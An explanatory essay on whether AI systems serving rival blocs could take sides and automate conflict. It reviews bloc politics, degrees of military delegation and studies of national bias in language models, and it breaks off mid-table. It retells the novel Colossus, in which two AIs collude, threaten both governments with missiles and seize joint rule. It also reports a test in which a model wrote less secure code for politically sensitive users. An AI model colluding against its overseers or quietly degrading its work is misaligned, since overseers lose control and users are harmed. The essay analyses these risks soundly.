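# Whether AI systems serving rival blocs would become antagonistic and automate conflict between states

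## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

The United States and China are building separate AI systems and using them for military, diplomatic and economic purposes. Some strategists fear that the systems of rival powers will turn hostile to one another and draw those powers into a conflict that no person chose.

Suppose two states claim the same reef. Each has an AI system that labels ships from radar and satellite images, drafts options for the fleet commander, and defends the navy's computer networks without waiting for a technician. One night a coastguard cutter from the first state turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat. The second state's system labels the turn as an approach and ranks sending a frigate first among the commander's options. The commander agrees. The first state's system then labels the frigate as a threat. At about the same time, the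 second state's network defence program, while tracing an intruder, sets off an alarm in the first state's naval network, whose defences respond by cutting a data link. By dawn two warships are within gun range of each other, and both governments are trying to work out how it happened.

How likely such a night is, and whether it ends in shooting, depends on who the rivals are, what it means for a machine to be hostile, and how much the commanders have let the machine do.

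### Blocs and civilisations

A bloc is a group of states that share political, economic and technical systems under a leading power. Some people go further and speak of rival civilisations, an idea that owes most to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), he defined a civilisation as the broadest cultural identity people have below that of being human. He counted seven or eight, including Western, Confucian, Islamic and Slavic-Orthodox, and predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between them.

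The evidence so far mostly contradicts that prediction. In *Clear and Present Strangers*, Henderson and Tucker (2001) examined wars between states from 1816 to 1992. They found that before the Cold War, states of similar civilisations were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones, and that between 1989 and 1992 civilisation made no significant difference. Four years is a short period for testing a theory about the decades to come. But in *Not letting evidence get in the way of assumptions*, Henderson (2005) looked at conflicts within states up to 1999 and found that many of the ethnic and religious ones were between members of the same civilisation. Huntington also offered a test case, reasoning that if civilisation is what counts, the likelihood of violence between Ukrainians and Russians "should be low", but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

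Political and economic blocs are easier to work with because one can measure them. The IMF's *Cold War II* (2023) used countries' votes at the United Nations to sort them into a Western bloc of mainly the United States and Europe, an Eastern bloc of mainly China and Russia, and a large non-aligned group. The IMF calls these blocs hypothetical. The Western and Eastern blocs together make up roughly 70 per cent of world GDP, compared with about 85 per cent for the two blocs of 1950. Trade has begun to follow the same lines. *Changing Global Linkages*, by Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, estimated that since the start of the war in Ukraine, trade between distant blocs has fallen by roughly 12 per cent and direct investment by roughly 20 per cent, relative to flows within a bloc.

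Governments have started to form blocs over AI. The economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, dates the split to two events. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the minerals, chips and computing sites that AI needs, and in July 2026 China gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Japan, Australia and South Korea are in the American group, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*; Russia and Pakistan are in the Chinese one. Each group includes countries from at least three of the civilisations on Huntington's map.

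The lists are also less separate than the word "bloc" suggests. Stanciuc describes a draft American letter telling 35 partner countries that they cannot belong to both camps, but Kazakhstan belongs to both. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and also wants the benefits of the American one. A former Kazakh diplomat says in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) that "everyone is hedging."

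### Three senses of antagonism, three degrees of delegation

A machine can be antagonistic by instruction, meaning that it acts against a rival because its owner ordered it to. If a navy's system jams the other side's radar on orders, the hostility is the navy's, and the system is antagonistic in the same sense as a torpedo.

A system is antagonistic by disposition if it favours its own side, or disfavours the rival, without being ordered to. In the reef example, such a system would label a sharp turn "hostile" when the cutter flies the rival's flag and "evasive" when an identical cutter flies a neutral one, although nobody asked for the distinction and perhaps nobody knows about it.

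Antagonism can also arise from interaction, when two systems respond to each other in ways that produce hostility neither owner wanted. Suppose both navies set their network defences to answer any probe with a slightly deeper one. The first stray signal would start an escalation. This would happen even if both navies ran identical software with no national leaning.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Changing a government's orders takes political action, while changing a system's disposition requires its developer to train it differently. Hostility that arises from the interaction between systems may not appear when engineers test each one alone, and the two navies at the reef are unlikely to test theirs together.

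Delegation means handing a task or a decision from people to a machine. The mildest degree is advice, where the system proposes and a person chooses. The next is execution, where a person decides to use force and sets the limits, and the machine carries it out. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, describe AI in the Ukraine war that predicts where to strike, which is advice, and AI that helps drones get round obstacles and identify targets, which is execution. They treat the two as parts of one transformation of war. At the furthest degree, the machine itself decides to use force. A system at the reef would have reached this degree if it could open fire on the frigate on its own assessment, with no officer having chosen to fight.

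The line between delegating the execution of a decision and delegating the decision itself is not sharp. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that many drones and other weapons already have modes that engage targets fully automatically. An officer who switches on such a mode for ten minutes against incoming missiles has delegated execution. If the officer leaves it on for a month in disputed waters, it is much harder to say who is deciding to attack.

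An AI system that only advises a commander can still end up making the decisions, because a commander who never overrules it has in effect handed them over. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, among the risks of people working with AI. Speed can also take decisions away from people. The Israeli researcher Liran Antebi, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, uses the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which automated decisions come so fast that people can barely take part in them.

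### The worry as a chain of four claims

Put together, the worry comes to this:

1. The AI systems of rival powers take sides.
2. States delegate real decisions to them.
3. The interaction of the systems escalates, meaning that it raises the intensity or widens the scope of a conflict.
4. The human and diplomatic restraints that would normally stop the escalation fail.

Each of these conditions can hold without the next. A foreign ministry might use a model that slants every summary towards the home government, but only to edit the prose of diplomats who know the files well. Two states might hand their air defences to systems that fire only when fired upon, so neither would escalate. Or the systems at the reef might bring the two warships into a standoff that the admirals then resolve by telephone.

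So evidence for one claim supports the overall worry less than it seems to. If, for illustration, each claim had an even chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Conclusively showing that AI systems take sides would double that to one in eight, because the other three claims would still be uncertain.

This arithmetic simplifies in two ways. First, a war that nobody chose does not strictly need the first claim, since the two network defences could provoke each other without favouring either side, though side-taking makes the danger worse. Second, the claims affect one another, so multiplying the four chances as if they were independent will probably give too low a figure. Puscas notes that a technical weakness in a system can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states, and a government that believes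 its rival has automated its forces may automate its own to keep up.

### Where the worry came from

The fear is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed the suggestion that the methods behind chess-playing machines might be used to plan military tactics. Wiener, a mathematician, thought this was both near and dangerous. By the end of the 1950s the US Air Force was running SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports and helped direct interceptor aircraft. People still gave the orders, but they relied on the computers to show them what was in the air.

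In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer called Colossus complete control of its nuclear weapons, on the theory that a machine without emotions will make the world safer. Colossus promptly detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two begin with simple mathematics and soon exchange messages that no human can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the line, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The machines keep up the threat until the humans restore the line, and then rule jointly.

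In *Colossus*, the superpowers' two machines, Colossus and Guardian, never fight each other, and they use the missiles to blackmail both governments at once. People sometimes cite the story as a parable of machine-made war between the superpowers, but it is closer to the opposite. The second claim in the chain above holds fully in the story, while the first fails because neither machine stays on its own country's side. The danger that machines might side with each other against their owners is separate from the danger that they carry their owners' quarrel forward.

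The best-known recent version of the worry comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In 2023 he said that between powers like China and America, "historically, a military confrontation was inevitable", but that nuclear weapons and AI had made the circumstances abnormal (Fortune, 2023). An essay he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, was published after his death. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024) describes an "AI security dilemma". In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response.

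The argument is that leaders believe a small lead in AI could decide a future war. Whoever first obtained an AI more intelligent than humans would want to make sure that nobody else did, and would assume that the rival was thinking the same. Sabotaging the rival's programme would look attractive well before any war. Neither side could tell how far ahead the other was, because progress in AI is hard to measure and laboratories can stop publishing. (In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out from the sudden absence of papers on fission that the Americans were building an atomic bomb.) This uncertainty would lead governments to put speed and secrecy before safety and deploy systems too early.

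Fear among human leaders drives all this. The essay gives reasons to expect hasty delegation and weak restraint, but very little reason to expect AI systems to take sides. It describes AI as "immune to fear and favor" and expresses hope that machines might one day help to negotiate peace. It openly leaves the question of escalation undecided. Machines with no conception of triumph or honour might settle disputes by calculated transfers of territory, or they might fight on where humans would have stopped, like a chess program with no rule for when the game ends. The essay offers reasoning by experienced people and a historical analogy or two, but reports no tests of how AI systems behave.

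### The machines in question

Today, the system that drafts the commander's options would most likely be a language model, which is an AI system trained to predict text. Language models can answer questions, give advice or act through software tools. The software that steers a drone or picks out a ship in a radar image is usually a narrower kind of AI.

A language model is trained in two stages, and a national leaning could enter at either. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. Over trillions of predictions, the model picks up grammar, facts, and whatever opinions are common in the text, so it could acquire a national leaning without anyone intending it. In post-training,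 developers shape how the model answers and behaves by giving it examples of good replies, scoring its attempts, and adjusting the weights towards the replies that score well. Companies use this stage to teach a model to be polite, to refuse certain requests, or to handle a disputed border in a particular way.

In late 2026, the United States and China build the leading models. American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access to the most advanced models and generally keep the weights private. Chinese developers compete with cheaper models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and publish the weights for anyone to download. Stanciuc reports that one of these models is closing in on the American leaders in capability as well as cost. France is trying to be independent of both countries through its company Mistral.

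AI models, however, can spread from one bloc to another. García-Herrero argues that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Developers can also copy much of a stronger model's ability by training a cheaper one on its answers, a practice called distillation that leaves almost no trace. American officials accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies. AsiaOne reports that the Saudi start-up Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while Saudi Arabia has a deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia to expand its computing. A navy in one bloc could end up taking advice from a model trained in the other, or from one that learned partly by imitating the other bloc's models. The navy's allegiance would then be a poor guide to which side the advice favours.

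## Do AI models already take the side of the country that built them?

Some AI models lean towards their developer's country when they judge international disputes. Others lean towards a rival, and the same model can change sides when researchers change the question or the language. In most tests, nobody told the models whom to favour, so the results are evidence about antagonism by disposition and about the first of the four claims, that the AI systems of rival powers take sides.

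### Swapping the names

One simple way to test whether a model favors a country is to describe a dispute between two countries, ask which behaved better, then swap the names and ask again. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used this method to test models from seven companies in the United States, France and China, with 79 stories and 28 pairs of countries. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second insists that the pilot meant to cross. Bladon and Bent asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably, because a model that merely prefers the first answer on a list will pick the same country both times. A real preference would make the answer change between the two questions, so their main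 results use the 31 stories on which it usually did.

The models had to answer A or B. A model gives each letter a probability before it writes one, and Bladon and Bent read those probabilities directly. They report the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the answer that favours China to the probability of the answer that favours the other country. A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable, a positive score means the answer favouring China is more probable, and a negative score means the answer favouring the other country is more probable.

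They tested each model after pretraining alone and again after post-training. After pretraining, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15, which means the odds of it favouring China were 0.86 to 1 (*e* to the power of -0.15), or a 46 per cent chance. The test could not distinguish this from even odds. After post-training it scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95 per cent chance. These are averages over many opponents. The post-trained model favoured China by about 77 to 1 against the United States, but by only about 2 to 1 against Indonesia.

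The leaning extended even to invented countries. Of eight made-up names, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while the French model, Mistral, rated Bretherland highest. The sound of the name must have been enough to influence Qwen's rating of Zhaodong, since there were no facts about the country to draw on.

Post-training moved six of the seven companies' models in the direction their home country would suggest. The American models (from Meta and Google) and Mistral moved away from China, while the models from Alibaba, Baichuan and Zhipu moved towards it. Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was the exception and moved slightly away from China.

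This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would turn up one time in eight (p = 0.125), and researchers usually want one in twenty or less. A test that also counts the size of each shift does meet that standard (p = 0.032). However, the Baichuan and Zhipu models moved towards China but ended up close to neutral, so only one of the four Chinese models clearly favoured China. Mistral counts as one of the six because it turned against China, although in English it disfavoured France too.

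The models were also mostly old, and all were small, with seven to nine billion weights each, compared with 397 billion for the largest Qwen3.5 model. The result also depends on making the model answer immediately. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 (about 2.3 to 1), and its final answers split almost evenly between China and its opponents. However, the stories leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and other subjects where Chinese companies' preferences are probably strongest, so the test may understate how far Chinese models lean.

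Larger and newer models show some of the same pattern. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven models 800 pairs of legal scenarios in which one country commits, for example, a war crime or an act of aggression against another. The two scenarios in each pair are identical except that the countries' names are swapped. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored how unevenly the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, more unevenly than invented countries or pairs like France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

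Some of any such score is noise, since a model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Abboud and colleagues checked for this by rewording the opening sentence of a prompt without changing the countries. Rewording alone produced a good deal of inconsistency, but swapping the countries added another 1.2 points for the rival pairs, about twice as much as for the controls.

The two Qwen3.5 models were 1.6 and 2.4 points more uneven when China was one of the two countries than when it was not, while no other model differed by more than about half a point. This is partly because they often rejected the story for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. The smaller model did this in 22 per cent of the rival pairs, compared with under 3 per cent for any model outside the Qwen family. But MiniMax, which is also Chinese, did not treat China differently. Alibaba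 seems to be doing something in two generations of Qwen that other Chinese companies are not.

### Where a leaning enters

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. Before post-training, six of their seven models were close to neutral on China, including Qwen, which had already been trained on a great deal of Chinese text. They cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible or whether anyone intended the result. Beijing requires Chinese models to reflect socialist values, which gives Alibaba, Qwen's developer, a motive to introduce bias deliberately, but a company could also do so by accident while training a model to be polite and avoid offence.

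There is good evidence that pretraining text matters too. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined an open collection of Chinese web pages of the kind that developers use for pretraining. It found that 1.6 per cent of the pages shared long runs of words with news that the Chinese state had written or selected, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Most of the matching pages came from neither government nor news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites.

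The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an American model from Meta, on articles scripted by the Chinese state, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country.

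These results conflict less than they seem to. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has not learned to give verdicts, so it may have absorbed a leaning that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out. Bladon and Bent accept they cannot rule this out. Waight and colleagues add that a leaning from pretraining can survive post-training, at least when nobody is trying to remove it. They do not know how closely their experiment resembles what companies do. Still, if the same thing happens in commercial models, a government can influence its rival's AI by publishing a lot of free text, and a model built in one bloc may carry the other bloc's phrasing.

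### Chinese models with American answers

If models took on the outlook of their home country, their moral values would probably reflect it. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One covers moral instincts such as care and loyalty, and the other covers whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

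All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models were a little closer to Chinese respondents than the American models were, but this difference was a tenth as large as the general tilt towards American answers. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, changed the results only slightly.

The researchers can only guess at the reasons. About half the text on the web is in English. Companies everywhere train their models to avoid harm, and American respondents put unusual weight on care for others. Chinese developers may also have distilled American models, copying some of their values along with their abilities.

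This counts against the idea that AI will divide along civilisational lines. It is weaker evidence about political blocs, because people in Shanghai can approve of divorce and still support Beijing in a dispute over a reef.

Historical disputes are closer to politics. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models each side's account of events such as the First Opium War. The models could choose one account, call both equally correct, or reject both. GigaChat, a Russian model, showed no sign of favouring Russia. It chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 per cent of the time, and over the Chinese one 71 per cent of the time. A larger version of Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion weights, most often called the American and Chinese accounts equally correct. It chose the American account in 31 per cent of cases and the Chinese account in 21 per cent, a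 much more even split than the smaller version's 77 to 1. The figures for America and China rest on 14 events, each put to the model three times, so the exact percentages do not mean much.

A country's name can affect a model's judgment even when there is no dispute. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two routine policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the government supporting each policy changed between versions of the text. Each cell in the table gives two average scores out of 100, the first when the model gave only a number and the second when it also had to give a short justification.

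| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The three American models rated the same policy lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated it about equally for all four governments until it had to explain its ratings, and then it also rated the policy lower for China and Russia. Its explanations, much like the American models', mentioned data sharing and ulterior motives. With ten runs for each combination of policy and government, the experiment can detect large gaps like these but not small ones. Not every gap is a fault, since a customs official might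 reasonably ask who will run the computers. But nobody asked the models to consider this, and when they gave only a number, a user could not have known that they had.

American models look far from loyal to the West in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), in contrast to the evidence so far. Chupilkin asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek to vote on 5,555 resolutions the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946. He told them to judge the text on its content and not to assume they represented any country. He then used a method from political science that places countries along a line according to how they vote, giving more weight to the votes that best separate them.

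On votes since 2001, all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The three American models were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. GPT-5 backed 96 per cent of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, while DeepSeek backed 36 per cent.

UN resolutions are full of principles that are hard to object to, so a model can agree with Moscow's votes without favouring Moscow. One resolution declaring a right to food passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A government may vote no because it dislikes a clause on trade or doubts the treaty that the resolution promotes, while a model that has only the text responds to the principle that hunger is bad. GPT-5 supported 97 per cent of all the resolutions, so its record will resemble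 that of any country that usually votes yes. DeepSeek's position is harder to explain, since it opposed more resolutions than it supported.

All these tests measure the opinions models give. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models will help someone who wants to gain power, take it from someone else, or see another party lose it. In one such request, a worker seeks a promotion that would displace their boss. *PowerBench* varies the nationalities of the person asking and the person affected, and covers 12 American and 12 Chinese models.

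The models treated nationalities differently. They refused slightly less often when a user on the Chinese side made a request that would take power from someone on the American side than when the sides were reversed. The effect was clear for requests that would weaken the other party without benefiting the user, for which the odds of refusal were 17 per cent lower. For outright power grabs, it was smaller and could have been chance. But the American and Chinese models showed the same pattern. Martorell and colleagues had expected the bias to follow the developer's country and found no sign that it did.

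The differences were also small in practice. The refusal rate differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and the Chinese side for any type of request, while average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent to 35 per cent across models. Someone planning to take power from a foreign rival would therefore gain far more by switching to a more compliant model than by switching to one from their own country.

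### The language of the question

For some questions, the language of the question matters more than the model's developer. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They turned each of 1,200 news stories into a general question with no names or places, such as one about the social effects of layoffs. They asked each question in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English.

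In Simplified Chinese, the researchers classed 6.8 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8 per cent of OpenAI's as containing Chinese state propaganda. In Traditional Chinese the rates were 2.4 and 1.6 per cent, and in English both were close to zero. A DeepSeek user writing in Simplified Chinese would therefore have avoided less than a third of the propaganda by switching to OpenAI's model, but nearly all of it by switching to English. Hostility to the United States varied more with the developer, appearing in 5 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of OpenAI's in any language.

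These figures should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the scoring and counted even a slight trace as propaganda. One person checked a sample and mostly agreed with its scores. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, and Taiwan has an obvious interest in the subject.

A later test by Ju-Chun Ko found the opposite pattern. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Chat did significantly worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese. Ko suggests that its developers may have tuned its English answers to spread Beijing's message abroad, but concedes that the data cannot separate this from other explanations. The two tests used different DeepSeek models, and a direct question about Taiwan is very different from one about layoffs, so it is hard to say in which language DeepSeek's models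 are more biased.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers the most languages of any survey and concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin gave GPT, Claude and Gemini ten statements favouring Russia's case and ten favouring Ukraine's, in 112 languages, and scored the answers from -100 (full agreement with Ukraine's side) to +100 (full agreement with Russia's). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts, scoring -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian and -43 in Mandarin.

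The differences between languages partly match differences in countries' politics. The public tended to view Russia more favourably in countries whose languages drew answers more favourable to Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among donor countries, those whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid for the size of their economies. Chupilkin thinks wartime propaganda may have entered the training text in many languages, although he did not trace any of it. The models' poor grasp of some languages probably accounts for some of the pattern. The weakest leaning towards Ukraine, -27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, and a model may give answers closer to neutral in a language it handles poorly. That would not explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, which these models handle well.

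The two navies at the reef might therefore still get different advice if they bought the same model. If one staff works in English and the other in Mandarin, each could get an account of events slightly closer to what its own side already believes.

### Why the results disagree

The tests measure different things, so a model's results may differ between them. Chupilkin's two experiments, one on policies and one on resolutions, show this most clearly because they used the same four models. GPT-5 rates a customs platform lower when Russia supports it, but also votes for thousands of resolutions that Russia supported. These results are compatible if the model has learned from its training text both that Russia is untrustworthy and that hunger is an outrage. The first experiment changed only the country's name, so only the country's reputation could affect the rating, while the second had the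 models judge principles. Moral surveys and requests for help with a promotion each measure something different again.

Reasoning also changes the answers. DeepSeek's answers turned against China and Russia when it had to justify its scores, and Qwen's strong leaning towards China mostly disappeared when it could write a sentence or two first. Gemini's answers became more favourable to both China and Russia when it explained them. PowerBench switched reasoning off, and Abboud and colleagues switched it off or set it low. People who use these models for serious work would often leave reasoning on, so published figures may not reflect the answers they get.

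A model's allegiance is therefore not a single quantity. The leanings are real in the sense that changing a country's name changes the answer by more than chance would. Qwen's special treatment of China and the American models' lower trust in Chinese and Russian endorsements fit the idea of rival blocs, but much of the other evidence does not. The Chinese models' answers reflect American values, a Russian model's answers favor the American account of the Cold War, and American models vote against the United States. The evidence supports a weak version of the first claim, that AI systems often take sides, but not the stronger version, that each system takes the side of the bloc that built it.

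### From a leaning to a hostile act

Even Qwen's 18 to 1 result only concerns which side was right. A model that rates China as justified in a dispute with Japan has not recommended acting against Japan. If it advised the Japanese navy, this leaning might make its advice more conciliatory, since it would tend to favor the Chinese side in an encounter at sea.

The more realistic danger is that a leaning slips into work that nobody thinks of as judgement. A model that summarises the night's reports at the reef, for instance, could give the commander a slanted picture to start from. The *Poli-Bias* results make this plausible, because the unevenness there showed up most in loaded wording and in how the models assigned responsibility. But none of these studies tested a military system, and most of them looked at single answers by a model with no mission and no orders. (Models that play advisers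 in simulated crises do give different advice depending on which country they advise.)

A navy would give its system orders, and orders easily override a model's leaning towards one country. Salnikov and colleagues told four models "You are a Chinese patriot" and asked them to answer from the Chinese perspective. All four then chose the Chinese account over the American one at least 93 per cent of the time, including a version of GPT-4o that had previously chosen the American account in 81 per cent of cases. Telling a model not to take sides works less well. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to be as neutral as possible, its leaning towards China fell by more than half, but it still favoured China by about 4 to 1. A government that wants a partisan model can apparently get one by adding a short instruction, whichever country built the model.

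In one case, political sensitivity seems to have affected the quality of a model's work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the American security company's test of DeepSeek-R1, which normally wrote code with serious security holes 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, The Hacker News (2025) reports, although the location had nothing to do with the programming. References to the Uyghurs or to Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing bans, also made the code less secure.

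CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of flaw, and its test covers one model from early 2025. According to SecurityBrief UK, its researchers think the effect is probably an accident of training rather than deliberate sabotage. If so, it is a poor example of a machine with hostile aims. But an engineer in Tibet would have the same flaws in the control system either way, and asking the model for its views on Tibet would not reveal them.

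## Can an AI system be made neutral between rival powers?

A developer can train a model to apply the same rule to two rival powers, but on a question that divides them, no answer will help or hurt both equally. Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced its leaning towards China without removing it. Better training could probably reduce it further, but deciding what that training should aim for is harder.

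### Procedure, aim and effect

Philosophers first studied this problem in governments, whose citizens disagree about religion and how to live. John Rawls distinguished several ways a state might be neutral between their views. According to Rudisill's *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, a procedure is neutral if its justification rests on no values, or only on values that everyone affected shares. A policy is neutral in aim if nobody adopted it to promote one view over another. Neutrality of effect is more demanding because the policy must leave no view more successful than its rivals.

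Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he thought it impossible because a country's schools always make the social climate more favourable to some ways of life. Rudisill credits his theory with neutrality of both procedure and aim, while Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, reads him as claiming only neutrality of aim.

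Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve, but it permits too much favouritism. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines a government that gives one church official status because it expects this to win the state more respect, and that has no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. Its aim is neutral, yet it has plainly favoured one religion. An AI company would do much the same if it trained its model on Beijing's account of Taiwan purely to keep its licence to operate in China.

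Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which means giving rival groups equivalent help whatever the outcome. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Softball players and cricketers get the same right to use it, even though the town has so few cricketers that they may never play a game.

Joseph Raz, another philosopher, defined neutrality more strictly, as helping or hindering the parties to a contest to an equal degree. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) retells Raz's example of Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one side was short of. Withholding it would hurt that side, but most people would say that starting to supply it in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. Whether Uruguay counts as neutral depends on the baseline against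 which its conduct is compared, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", which some AI researchers take as encouragement to get as close to it as they can. But Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline. Two parties that have agreed on a baseline can say which of two actions departs from it further, but without that agreement each can call the other's idea of balance biased.

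### Four answers about Taiwan

Suppose a user asks a model whether Taiwan is part of China. Beijing says it is. Taiwan's government says the country, which it calls the Republic of China, is already sovereign. The United States acknowledges Beijing's position without endorsing it and sells Taiwan weapons.

If the model refused to answer, the user would rely on other sources. In Shanghai, the Chinese state has approved most of these, and in Taipei, most treat Taiwan as self-governing. Refusal leaves each government with whatever advantage it already has. Iwasa makes the same point with the example of a father who stays out of his children's quarrel, knowing that the older and stronger child will win.

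An AI system could instead list the positions on Taiwan's status. Many Western readers would find this the fairest answer, but Beijing holds that there is nothing to debate, so presenting the question as open already concedes a point to Taipei. Leaving out Taipei's view would concede far more to Beijing. Countries disagree about which questions are controversial. *Apolitical Intelligence* (Rystrøm, 2023) gives the example of gun control, which divides Americans but hardly comes up in Denmark.

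A model that followed international law would have to decide what the law is. Japan renounced Taiwan in the peace treaty of 1951, which did not name a recipient. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing, in a resolution that does not mention Taiwan. Beijing says this settled the island's status, but Washington disagrees. Taiwan has a population, a territory, a government and foreign relations, which are the usual tests of statehood, but only about a dozen governments have full diplomatic relations with it. A model will lean towards Taipei if it gives more weight to those tests, and towards Beijing if it gives more weight to recognition.

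Finally, the model could follow the user's local law, much as Google Maps draws some disputed borders differently for viewers in different countries. It would tell a student in Shanghai that Taiwan is a province of China and a student in Taipei that it is not. Both governments might accept this, since the model would present each one's position at home. But this approach rewards governments for legislating about what is true, and it would give the two navies at the reef opposite accounts of whose waters they were in.

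Neutrality gets harder with more parties, as Iwasa shows with an example. If one person wants -4 units of something and another wants 6, a supply of 1 is five units away from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, that supply favours the third person, and no number is equally far from all three. A supply of 1,000 would miss everyone's wishes by almost the same proportion, but nobody wants 1,000. A refusal to discuss Taiwan is a little like that supply of 1,000, because it disappoints all the governments involved and its effects are still unequal.

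### Eight ways to get closer

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) accepts that true neutrality cannot be achieved and proposes eight techniques for approximating it. Four apply to a single answer (the output level), three to one system's behaviour over many answers (the system level), and one to all the systems that people can use (the ecosystem level). The table applies each technique to the question about Taiwan.

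| Level | Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and may miss facts they need |
| Output | Avoidance | The model says something related, such as the island's population | The reply can confuse, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
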